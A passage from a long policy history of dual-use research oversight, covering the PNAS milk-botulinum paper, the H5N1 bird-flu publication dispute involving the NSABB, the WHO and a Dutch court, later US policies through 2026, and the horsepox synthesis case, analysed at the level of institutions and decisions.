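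No such attack is known to have happened since. That supports Alberts only weakly, because in Leitenberg's view an attack was hardly feasible even with the paper.

Secrecy may have caused some of the error. According to Detlefsen, government scientists had studied the same scenario in the 1950s, and researchers had returned to it more recently. Both studies suggested that pasteurisation gave much better protection than Wein assumed, but neither was public, so Wein had to rely on experiments with other foods. The journal's reviewers were presumably no better informed. The officials who objected to the alarming estimate had unpublished evidence that could have corrected it.

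### How the journal had reviewed the paper

PNAS had considered the security question. In January 2003 editors and scientists met for a day at the academy and drew up the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), which Nicholas Cozzarelli, the editor of PNAS, signed. The signatories accepted that an editor may occasionally find that a paper would do more harm than good, and should then have it changed or reject it. Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, reported that PNAS had given the milk paper the special security review it had promised for such cases.

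The editors had agreed on little beyond a principle. In his slides *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, explained that no system existed for alerting the authorities, although an editor could choose to do so. *Nature* asked its security reviewers whether publication might be undesirable, rather than giving them a checklist, which could miss unforeseen risks.

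According to figures Campbell also collected, PNAS had handled more than 100 papers involving the agents on the government's highest-priority list for bioterrorism, and before the milk paper it had not refused, delayed or altered any of them on security grounds. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology had reviewed more than 500 papers on regulated pathogens and toxins and withheld none. If we treat these papers as independent draws, no refusals in about 600 means the underlying refusal rate is probably below 0.5%. That rate describes the editors' behaviour, but we can infer little from it about how many of the papers were dangerous, because a perfect screen applied to harmless papers would give the same figures as a screen that never stops anything.

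Elisa Harris, another analyst at the University of Maryland, thought the dispute showed that the 2003 statement was not enough and that journals needed real guidelines. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article on vulnerability studies and similar unclassified material, argues that people should voluntarily be more disciplined about what they release, and that this doesn't require draconian limits on speech. Neither proposal would have settled what PNAS should do about Wein's model, because the experts disagreed about the facts.

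### What owning the journal allowed

HHS had no power to enforce its request that the academy not publish the paper. The National Academies noted in 2017 that the First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to restrict research it did not fund, even research useful to bioterrorists, and that its authority may be limited even over research it did fund. The academy could therefore refuse, and because it owned the journal, it needed no one else's consent to publish.

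However, the academy could release the paper but not suppress it. If Alberts had refused, Wein and Liu could have sent it to another journal or put it on a website. The academy was just one of several parties able to release the information, so the unilateralist's curse still applied.

The academy was independent of the department, but neither was a neutral judge. Wein and Liu wanted the government to make protective measures compulsory, while the FDA, part of HHS, relied on voluntary guidelines. Simonson may have been sincere, but his department was objecting to a paper that criticised its own policy. The academy also had a stake in the decision, though a smaller one. Its editors had already accepted the paper, and an institution that depends on scientific publishing finds it easier to publish a paper than to withhold it.

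The academy knew only what officials chose to tell it about threats. The passages of Simonson's letter that reporters quoted concern the paper's contents and give no evidence about who might use it. At the meeting, the academy learned that pasteurisation had improved, which made publication look safer. If the agencies had secret evidence that publication was dangerous, Alberts could not have weighed it unless they showed it to him.

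### What academies are set up to do

Judging a single manuscript under a deadline is unusual work for an academy. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private institution to advise the nation on science, and its members elect new members for their research. Joseph Henry, an early president, established the custom of waiting for the government to ask for advice, which it did twice in his ten years in office.

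Requests are now more common. In the 2000s the academy and its sister bodies for engineering and medicine appointed more than 8,000 scientists a year to over 500 committees, according to CSPI, an American consumer group. They mainly produce consensus studies. A sponsor, often a federal agency, pays for each study and agrees a statement of task. A committee of experts then gathers evidence and writes a report, which other experts review before publication. This commonly takes more than a year. Members can obtain security clearances when the subject requires it, as the 1982 panel did.

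The National Academies' advice is not binding, but it can be very influential. After 2001, lawmakers drew heavily on one of the academies' reports when they designed the science directorate of the new Department of Homeland Security. But a committee that takes a year to report is of little use to an editor who must decide within days. Alberts could answer HHS within a month because he was acting as a publisher and did not need a consensus study.

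### The reports of 2004 and 2017

In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a committee of the academies had already identified seven types of experiment that called for special review and proposed a standing national board to advise on them. The geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the committee, had also joined the journal editors' statement. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in March 2004, but the board first met on 30 June 2005, two days after the milk paper appeared (*Inaugural Meeting*, 2005). Alberts suggested that the board use the paper as a case study.

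A list of risky research makes a reviewer's task clearer, but it can miss work that nobody anticipated. Fink's list probably would not have caught the paper, because its seven types all concern work on microbes or toxins, such as making a vaccine ineffective, and Wein and Liu had only made calculations. The federal policy of 2012 had the same gap. It named botulinum toxin among its 15 agents, but it applied only to projects that also involved one of seven kinds of experiment.

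Fink's committee warned too that American oversight would "afford little protection" unless other countries adopted something similar.

In a 2017 report on dual-use research, the National Academies found that editors, and researchers outside federally funded institutions, still had no regular way to ask government experts about a worrying manuscript. PNAS would have been hardly better placed than in 2005. The advisory board could not restrict publication, and its remit had shrunk after the dispute over bird flu. The academies also reported that no federal agency had used voluntary redaction to manage a risky project under the 2012 policy.

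The committee thought that intervening at the start of a project works better than intervening at publication. That seems right for laboratory work, where a funder can still change the experiment. Intervening early in Wein's case would have required some foresight, because the objection was to particular details in the finished text.

The 2017 committee made no recommendations because its statement of task did not ask for any. This limits academies as arbiters, since they can be frank about a gap but may be unable to say what should fill it if the sponsor has not asked. The gap remains, and FAS's *Transforming American Biosecurity* points out that the United States still has no government body whose main task is to detect and prevent biological threats to the country. A 2026 bill would take a first step towards one.

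### Germany and the Netherlands

German scientists chose to have the judgement made locally. In 2014 the Leopoldina (the national academy) and the German Research Foundation (the main public funder of university research) issued joint recommendations on security-relevant research, which asked universities and research institutes to form ethics committees. A researcher who sees a risk of serious misuse can take a project to the local committee, which advises on whether and how to go ahead. The two bodies also agreed to set up a joint committee to promote the recommendations, and it supports the local committees.

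Neither level can forbid a publication by law, but an institution can act on the advice as an employer, and a funder can attach conditions to a grant. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, had wanted firmer control through a statute and a national commission that researchers would have to consult before starting the most worrying projects.

The German arrangement has a clear advantage over Fink's list because it covers every discipline, and so would cover a mathematical model of an attack on food. A local committee can also meet quickly and knows the people involved. But it has no more threat intelligence than PNAS had, and it may hesitate to obstruct a colleague. Separate committees can also reach different decisions on similar work, which brings back the problem of many holders deciding independently.

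The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wrote a biosecurity code of conduct for scientists in 2007. In 2013, after the bird flu dispute had reached the Netherlands, it recommended a single standing national committee to assess and advise on dual-use research in the life sciences. One committee would see more cases than any university's and could treat them more consistently. As with the German bodies, its influence would depend on researchers bringing it their work and on others acting on its advice.

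### Academies working together

Academies also advise governments elsewhere. South Africa's government asked its academy to examine the country's laws and laboratory practice on biosafety and biosecurity, and in 2015 the academy reported concerns about both the legislation and how it was applied. The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of academies, has issued principles on biosecurity and lets its members compare such work.

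In June 2018 the partnership helped to organise a workshop in Zagreb, with more than 70 participants from 30 countries. Revill, Husbands and Bowman (2018) recorded the discussion in *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization explained that its journals have professional editors and a board that knows about dual-use problems, whereas many journals depend on volunteer academics with little time for them. Others pointed out that scientists increasingly post papers online before any journal has reviewed them, so even a well-prepared editor sees these papers too late to prevent their release.

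One workshop participant proposed a clearing house that would advise anyone with a worrying manuscript. PNAS could have consulted it before sending out the press copies. But workshop proceedings record the views of individuals, and neither the partnership nor the American academies endorsed the proposal.

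## Two bird flu papers, 2011 to 2013: a national board, the WHO and a Dutch court disagree

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted one to *Nature*. The virus rarely infected people and hardly ever passed from one person to another, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Both research teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a rough substitute for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

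Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The papers gave health officials reason to prepare for this and described some of the genetic changes to look for in birds. The same details might help someone make a pandemic virus on purpose. *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* (Butler) reports that the government's advisers also feared that publication would draw more laboratories into the work, making an accidental escape more likely.

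In 2005 the editors of PNAS had no outside body to consult about the milk paper. In the flu case, the Dutch government, an American advisory board and a panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) all judged the same research within about five months. A Dutch court later ruled on the government's actions.

### The American board and its method

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), created in 2004, gives non-binding advice to the health department and other federal agencies that fund or conduct life sciences research. In early 2012 most of its members were university scientists, and a few came from industry, foundations and a biodefence institute.

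The NSABB had worked out a method for such cases in 2007. Its *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* starts from the principle that restrictions on publishing should be rare. A reviewer first asks what a paper reveals and how new it is, then whether anyone could misuse the information directly, how soon, and with how much skill. If there is no foreseeable risk, the analysis stops. Otherwise the reviewer weighs the benefits over a similar period and makes separate decisions about content (whether to publish the paper as it is, add context or remove details), timing (now or after some agreed condition is met) and distribution (everyone, selected people or nobody).

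The method has no scores or thresholds, so two careful reviewers can answer every question and still disagree. According to a footnote, limiting distribution "is not a consideration for most scientific journals", though it may make sense early in a project. A journal can remove a paragraph, but it has no department for vetting the people who then ask to see it. Within a few months, this lack of vetting was the main practical problem with the board's advice.

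### December 2011: redaction

The board reviewed both manuscripts in the autumn of 2011. Its members considered who might want to misuse the work, whether they could, and how well health systems could cope with an outbreak. They found a risk of public harm "of unusually high magnitude" and unanimously recommended that the journals report the general result but leave out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. Twenty-two members explained their reasoning in *Science* in January 2012 and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their article and the other official statements on the case.

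The redaction would have reduced only the data hazard. Anyone who read the shortened papers or the newspaper coverage would still have learned that H5N1 can become transmissible between mammals, and the board wanted people to know this so that governments would prepare.

The health department accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and editors in December. Butler reports that both journals agreed to the advice in principle, on condition that the government find a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. The plan therefore combined redaction with restricted access, but no system for providing that access existed yet.

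On 20 January the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, and NIH and other American agencies joined them. The halt gave time for discussion but did not affect the manuscripts, which authors, referees, editors and officials in at least two countries had already seen.

### February 2012: the WHO's experts prefer full publication

No treaty or resolution had given the WHO, the United Nations' health agency, the job of judging scientific papers. Its first concern was the sharing of flu viruses. Researchers depend on countries where the viruses circulate to send them samples, and in May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, all WHO member states had adopted a framework under which those countries share viruses and receive part of the benefits. The two teams had obtained their viruses through the WHO's network, and a country that supplies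 viruses can reasonably expect to be told what they might turn into. On 30 December the WHO warned that the research must not undermine the new agreement.

The WHO then held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. It invited 22 participants, including people who knew the studies, their oversight or the plans for publishing them, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. The participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and heard from the researchers, who also presented unpublished data. In its report, the WHO mentions no briefing on who might want to misuse the work.

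The participants thought redaction would fail, for two reasons. The methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. And nobody could say how to get the missing details to the right people in many countries, which organisation would choose those people, or who would be liable for a leak. If 200 people had received the details and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, through malice or carelessness, the chance of at least one leak would have been 87%.

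American law made sharing harder still. A footnote in the government's dual-use policy of March 2012 warns that restricting publication may have implications under the export control laws. Those laws largely exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly. A laboratory that held back part of its results might lose the exemption for that part and then need a licence to send it to a health ministry in Asia.

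The participants agreed that full disclosure was preferable from a public health perspective, but said that a campaign to explain the studies to the public and a review of the safety and security questions raised by the new knowledge should come first. The halt to experiments should continue in the meantime. Their conclusions did not bind the authors, the journals or any government. David Fidler, an expert in security law at Indiana University, told Butler that the deadlock remained, because the American officials and the NSABB's chairman, Paul Keim, still opposed full publication.

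### Whether the WHO's panel was one-sided

Butler described the experts in Geneva as "mainly flu researchers", and Fouchier and Kawaoka were both there to make their case. Researchers in the field had a stake in the decision, since a precedent for redaction could have affected their future papers. One might therefore suspect that the WHO's choice of participants determined the outcome.

The WHO replied that the meeting had a narrow purpose. Keiji Fukuda, the official responsible, said that later meetings with wider participation would take up the overall risks and benefits of such work. The choice of experts suited the narrow question, because virologists are best placed to judge whether another competent virologist could reconstruct the missing details. But the participants went beyond that question when they concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks, and flu researchers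 have no special authority on that.

Two other pieces of evidence count against the charge. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought nobody should have funded the studies, but he too saw little to gain from restricting the papers, because many flu researchers had already read them. The NSABB, whose members came from a much wider range of fields, changed its mind six weeks after the Geneva meeting. All of its voting members then favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, so the make-up of the WHO's panel probably made little difference to the verdict on that paper. A third of them still objected to publishing Fouchier's paper, whereas Fouchier recalled only unanimity or strong consensus in Geneva. A broader panel would probably have reached the same majority view but recorded a serious dissent.

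The comparison is imperfect, because the board knew what the WHO's experts had concluded and was looking at revised papers.

### March and April 2012: the board reverses itself

The NSABB met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. This time its members questioned the authors, read unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, and received a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarification.

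The majority concluded that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They now thought that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials monitor wild viruses. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information, which could damage cooperation on flu. This worry was similar to the WHO's concern about sharing viruses.

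The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper was immediately usable and that his altered virus appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain he had started from. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently, so looking for the laboratory's mutations could distract officials from more important ones, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

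Much of the disagreement was thus about how dangerous Fouchier's virus actually was. Bruce Alberts had published the milk paper as president of the National Academy of Sciences and now edited *Science*. In *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), a CIDRAP News report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, he said that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and was fatal only when researchers put extremely high doses directly into the animals' windpipes. If the first manuscript had made this clear, the board might have been less alarmed in December. But ferrets are only a rough guide to how the virus would affect people, and the dissenters had heard the same clarifications and were not reassured.

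The board's membership can hardly have changed much in three months, so the explanation for its reversal must lie in what the members knew and what options they had. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) quotes their statement that the additional information had changed their "risk-benefit calculation". Ebright gave a more practical explanation in Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, saying that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. Both explanations are plausible, and the failure to arrange restricted access matters for either. In December the board could recommend a version that kept the details from attackers but gave them to health officials. By March that option had gone, and withholding the details would have meant withholding them from nearly everyone.

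The board was not satisfied with this way of deciding. Both the majority and the minority called for a secure way to share sensitive findings, and the board expected researchers to produce results soon that should not circulate widely. It also asked that Fouchier's published paper contain nothing that would let a reader build a highly dangerous virus that spreads through the air.

On 20 April the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed with the board. This government decision was still advice to the two journals. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. No academy had a formal role, although the Royal Society in London hosted a two-day public discussion shortly after the board's vote.

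The case also offers some evidence about how long such results can stay secret, because two groups independently reached similar ones at about the same time. According to CIDRAP News, Fouchier said that the two groups' mutations partly overlapped, which had shocked both him and Kawaoka. Suppressing one paper would have protected little if the other was published. But both groups were expert, well funded and working openly on the problem, so their timing is a poor guide to how quickly a hostile group would have succeeded.

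### The Dutch export licence

The American decision settled the matter for Kawaoka but not for Fouchier, who worked under Dutch law. In March the Dutch government had said it was examining whether export controls could be used to block his paper, and Alberts promised that *Science* would consult the government before publishing. Collins acknowledged in his April statement that the Netherlands was conducting its own review.

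The Dutch government based its licence requirement on a 2009 European Union regulation on exports of goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The regulation covers technology connected with listed pathogens, and sending a manuscript to a journal in Washington can count as an export. Fouchier objected that ordinary scientific publication should not need the state's permission. He applied for a licence under protest in April 2012, and the government granted it within days. *Science* published his paper in June, about seven weeks after Kawaoka's appeared.

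Erasmus Medical Center then contested the licence requirement in court, because the same requirement could apply to its next paper. The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information that is already public, and the centre argued that these exemptions covered Fouchier's work. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem read the exemptions narrowly and ruled that the government had been entitled to demand a licence. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, leaving open whether a paper like Fouchier's needs a licence.

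The court in Haarlem considered whether the government could require its permission for publication, so it did not contradict the WHO or the NSABB about the danger of the paper. By then the Dutch licensing authority, the only body involved that could legally have stopped a paper, had already approved publication.

The licensing power came too late to stop the most important export, because *Science* and the American board had received the original manuscript months before the licensing question was settled. A refusal would also have applied only to the Dutch paper. National authorities apply the European regulation, and another member state might have read the exemption for basic research more generously. An advantage of licensing is that the licensing office can consult the security services and impose a delay, which an advisory board cannot do. But if scientists cannot tell beforehand which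 papers need a licence, some will apply for one they do not need and others will avoid the subject, much as American cryptographers feared in the 1970s.

### From judging papers to judging grants

The NSABB had argued for some time that officials should look for dual-use risks at the start of a project rather than when a manuscript is ready. The government adopted this approach in a policy issued on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the flu papers. The policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 listed pathogens and toxins if the work could have any of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. An agency could then have the experiment changed or agree with the researchers how to communicate the results. If that was not enough, it could ask the researchers to redact their results voluntarily, classify the work or end the funding.

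Ebright called the policy a tremendous step forward because it made prior review compulsory. But he saw a serious weakness in letting the agencies that funded the research assess its risks, with no independent body to check their assessments. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, said that a first review had found fewer than ten projects that needed further risk management.

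The government revised these arrangements several times. A second policy in 2014 made universities and other research institutions responsible for oversight too. In October that year the White House began a review of gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, with the NSABB as its official advisory body. The review led in 2017 to guidance on reviewing proposals that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A single policy in 2024 was meant to replace both earlier policies and the 2017 guidance.

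The policy had hardly any time to work before President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research on 5 May 2025. According to Congress's audit office, the GAO, the order directed the White House science office to strengthen the oversight of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to issue guidance on suspending that funding in the meantime. NIH told researchers in its *Implementation Update* (2025) how it would terminate or suspend such projects. In September, the American magazine *Reason* (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told the magazine that he was very disappointed.

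The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order, and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It keeps almost the same seven effects as the 2012 policy but drops the list of 15 agents, so it can apply to any biological agent. It forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these effects, whereas the 2012 policy required a review. The possible harms include information hazards.

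Projects that only might have such an effect go to a new review body of officials and outside experts. It is supposed to advise the funding agency within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and the intelligence services must have a chance to share what they know. This partly answers Ebright's criticism, because a body other than the funder now examines the proposal. It also gives reviewers a source of threat intelligence, which the NSABB had for the flu papers only at its second review. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set up the body and make the final decision on each grant.

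Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments would probably fall under the ban today, because both changed how the virus spreads and which animals it can infect. Since Fouchier's work was done abroad, the agency would also have to check that the foreign institution meets American standards of oversight. The American ban would not prevent the same experiments if a foreign government or foundation paid for them, and researchers could still submit the resulting papers to *Science* or *Nature*.

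The policy offers little for that situation. It suggests that journals "should consider" special review procedures for risky manuscripts, and it requires federally funded authors to tell a journal about any conditions on their work if the journal asks. A grant can carry conditions on how researchers share information, and a researcher or institution that breaks the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These sanctions are serious, but they affect only those who want federal money. The ban does not cover privately funded research. Institutions that also receive federal money must report such work, and the government has said only that it will explore further rules. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, adds on its web page for the policy that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

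Microbiologists were mostly worried about the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the objection of ASM, a professional society, that the broad categories could stop research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, also had doubts. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that agencies could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The definition depends on whether a study has a "substantial risk" of producing a dangerous virus. The NSABB split 12 to 6 on that sort of question with the finished paper in front of it, and a review body that sees only a proposal will have less information.

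NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. Counting from the date of the policy, the review body was due by 18 October and the guidance for research institutions by 17 November.

### What became of the NSABB

Under the new policy, the new body, not the NSABB, reviews proposals. The NSABB had been losing influence for years. In July 2014 federal officials dismissed 11 of its 23 members by email on a Sunday night. Two of them told Reuters that they had had no warning (Begley and Morgan, 2014). The dismissals came during a scandal over safety lapses in government laboratories, when independent advice on dangerous pathogens might have been particularly useful.

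The way the government runs the board has always limited its independence. Under the charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, the health secretary appoints the members, NIH provides the staff, and an NIH employee approves every meeting and its agenda. NIH had also funded both flu studies. The members still recommended redaction in 2011, against the wishes of NIH's grantees, but a board in that position can work only when the government wants it to. The charter concentrates on advice about policies and oversight, though the board could still review a disputed manuscript if the secretary asked for its opinion.

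In 2025 the health department terminated 75 of its 273 advisory committees. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists the NSABB among the committees that were neither terminated nor formally inactive. Federal law requires the board to exist, which may have protected it. In September 2026 the board's NIH page listed five voting members out of a possible 25, and no meeting after November 2024. The charter on the page dated from April 2024 and would lapse after two years unless the government renewed it.

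The board's last listed assignment was to advise on the risks of computer models and datasets in biology, including when developers should release AI models that could help someone design a pathogen. Its advice had to follow the 2024 policy, which the government has since replaced. The 2026 policy bans purely computational research only if it involves a foreign entity on the government's list of concern. It otherwise leaves the subject to a group of officials that the White House science office will convene to monitor developments.

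## The synthesis of horsepox virus, 2016 to 2018: the WHO is told but cannot decide

The WHO has more authority over smallpox research than over research on any other disease. It led the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980. The disease had killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, and hardly anyone is immunised against it today. Only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia's Novosibirsk region, may keep variola, the virus that causes smallpox. In 2016 a member of the WHO's smallpox committee told his colleagues that he had synthesised horsepox virus, a relative of variola, but the committee had no power to decide whether he should publish.

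The relative was horsepox, which is not a significant disease in humans and is probably extinct in nature. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta in Canada had assembled it from synthetic DNA by the summer of 2016. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work because it hoped to develop horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine. Esvelt (2018) points out in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that nobody disputes the assembled virus was physically harmless. Critics worried about the information, because the same approach might help someone recreate variola.

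NPR's *Did pox virus research put potential profits ahead of public safety?* (2018) gives the fullest account of what followed. Evans reported the result at the committee's annual meeting in November 2016, as a late addition to the agenda. Tonix announced its vaccine project the following March. A couple of journals rejected the manuscript, and at least one mentioned biosecurity. The open-access journal PLOS ONE published it on 19 January 2018, although several outside experts had written to ask it not to.

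### The university and the Canadian regulators

Canadian law looked well suited to such a case, but it leaves the institution to review the risk and decide how to reduce it, according to ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*. Since December 2015, institutions have needed a licence to work with dangerous human pathogens (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018, *Policy Case Study*). Research institutions must also submit a plan for finding and managing dual-use risks, which the University of Alberta had done. These rules apply whoever pays for the research.

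The university's biosafety officers approved the experiment. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought this was the wrong kind of review. Biosafety officers mainly ask whether a virus could escape and infect people or animals nearby, whereas the greatest risk here came from what readers would learn from the paper. Inglesby (2018) also reports in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that Evans himself believed the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of some steps in the work. Reviewers often depend on the applicant to tell them what is unusual about a project. The university has not published details of its review.

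Noyce and Evans (2018) write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that they asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the manuscript and that the agencies' comments guided the final version. The university's lawyers also checked that publication would not break any law. The agencies could therefore influence the paper, and perhaps they did, but they probably could not have stopped it. Possessing variola is a crime in Canada, but the team had only made horsepox. Horsepox was also not on the common export control list of the Australia Group, to which Canada and the United States belong, so Canada probably lacked the licensing power that the Dutch government had used in the bird flu case.

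### The funder

Tonix wanted the paper published. Its head, Seth Lederman, told NPR that the company could not communicate with investors and partners without publishing, and that a patent application would make the work public anyway. He also said the company may have spent less time on the implications than one might think, because success had seemed so unlikely.

American rules on dual-use research did not apply to a private company paying for work abroad. According to NTI, a Washington organisation concerned with nuclear and biological threats, the rules would probably not have covered a federally funded project in the United States either, because horsepox was not on their list of agents. A privately funded project in Canada would also be largely outside the 2026 policy.

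The US government nevertheless gave Tonix a reason to pursue the project. Under a 2016 law, a company that wins approval for a medicine against certain security threats can receive a voucher for faster review of another drug. It can sell the voucher, possibly for hundreds of millions of dollars. The government offered this reward without requiring any dual-use review of the research behind the vaccine.

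An outside reviewer at the design stage might have made the synthesis unnecessary simply by asking where else one could get horsepox. The paper described the only known natural specimen as "unavailable for investigation", but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had one, and Evans had located it in 2014. He told NPR that the CDC would have supplied it for research. He had worried that a forgotten restriction on the specimen might later prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. Lederman said he did not learn of the specimen until February 2017 and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus had he known.

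### The WHO's smallpox committee

The Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research has unusual powers for a WHO body. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, it oversees all research with live variola virus, inspections of the two repositories, sequencing of virus samples and distribution of viral DNA to other researchers. Scientists need its permission to experiment with the live virus. A subcommittee examines the proposals, and WHO records that all those it approved in 2013–2014 were requests to extend existing work. WHO also recommends that nobody outside the two repositories hold more than 20% of the variola genome, and many countries follow this recommendation.

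The committee reports every year to the World Health Assembly, the meeting of the WHO's member states, and its authority comes from the Assembly's resolutions. The committee's supervision works in practice because there are only two authorised stocks and the governments that hold them have accepted it.

None of this covered Evans's project. The committee has authority over variola and its DNA, but not over horsepox, which is a different virus, or over manuscripts. Inglesby objects that nobody asked for the committee's approval, but there was no approval for Evans to seek. He also objects that the committee's members heard about the work only when it was finished, and they had good reason to feel badly treated. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford who was attending his first meeting, called the experiment "a unilateral act".

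Noyce and Evans say they told the WHO about their research interests. In 2015 the WHO had convened a scientific working group and then an advisory group on what synthetic biology meant for smallpox. Evans took part, and disclosed on his conflict-of-interest form that he was discussing a possible contract with a company that wanted to synthesise a poxvirus. "They knew I was doing this," he told NPR. The WHO may still not have recognised the significance of this, because an official reads such a form to see whether an expert might be biased and may not ask whether the planned experiment is dangerous.

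The committee could still have given advice, as the WHO's experts had on the bird flu papers in February 2012, and it had 14 months between Evans's presentation and publication to do so. There is no sign that it tried to get the paper delayed or redacted. The WHO did act on Evans's commercial interest by ending his membership of the committee in 2017, after he declared his relationship with Tonix. Evans said he would not gain personally if the vaccine reached the market, though he worked as a consultant for the company.

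### The journal's own committee

The decision therefore fell to PLOS ONE. Its publisher had a dual-use committee of editors and outside experts, which many journals lack. The chairman was Grant McFadden, a poxvirus expert at Arizona State University. He and about six colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks and did not consult outside security experts. According to the publisher's statement, reprinted in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), the committee concluded that the study used known methods and gave no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". It agreed unanimously that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

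In the same article, Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, called this conclusion misleading because the authors had described how they overcame several obstacles specific to this family of viruses. Endy also said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. McFadden replied that professional synthetic biologists would consider the advance fairly minor.

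McFadden may have been right about the professionals, but they needed the paper least. A poxvirus specialist can judge very well whether a technique is new to other specialists, but is probably a poor judge of how much a clear written account would help a competent scientist from another field. Inglesby made the related point that putting the full procedure in one paper was unwise even if the advance was small. Arturo Casadevall, editor of the journal *mBio*, told NPR that scientific expertise does not enable editors to judge how others might misuse a result. He wanted a national board that editors could consult.

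The committee's independence was also open to question. McFadden served on the WHO's smallpox committee, his own laboratory modified poxviruses, and he knew Evans well, as "pretty much" everyone in the field did. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but outsiders could have balanced them. The NSABB, a more varied group, had split over Fouchier's bird flu paper. The PLOS committee's unanimity may reflect its membership more than the clarity of the case.

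One of those who wrote to the journal asked why it could not hold back some details to allow time for a wider discussion. Ron Atlas, a member of the committee, did not see the letters until a few days before publication, though he doubted that they would have changed his mind. The publisher has not released the committee's deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever considered redaction or a delay. A refusal might have achieved little, because the researchers had already tried another journal after being rejected. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Inglesby concluded that oversight should come before an experiment starts.

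### The case for publication and the critics' answer

Noyce and Evans defended the work partly as vaccine research. Historical and genetic evidence suggests that the original smallpox vaccine may have come from horses, so horsepox might work as a vaccine with fewer side effects than the modern vaccines descended from it. They also expected synthetic biology to help researchers redesign poxviruses to attack cancers.

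The vaccine argument was weak. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found little scientific support for it and an even weaker business case. The United States already stockpiled a newer vaccine without the heart complications of the older ones, and in 2017 it signed a contract worth up to $532 million for more. Evans told NPR that he could argue either side, depending on the day. Inglesby pointed out that the researchers could have studied horsepox as a vaccine without publishing how they made it.

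Evans also argued that the experiment proved the danger was real, so people could no longer assume that guarding the two official stocks of the virus would keep smallpox from returning. According to WHO, the World Health Assembly came to accept that synthetic biology made it possible to create variola, and asked the smallpox committee to review which research still needed the live virus. Inglesby answered that Evans's reasoning could justify almost any dangerous experiment, because it allows someone to create a new risk in order to show that it exists.

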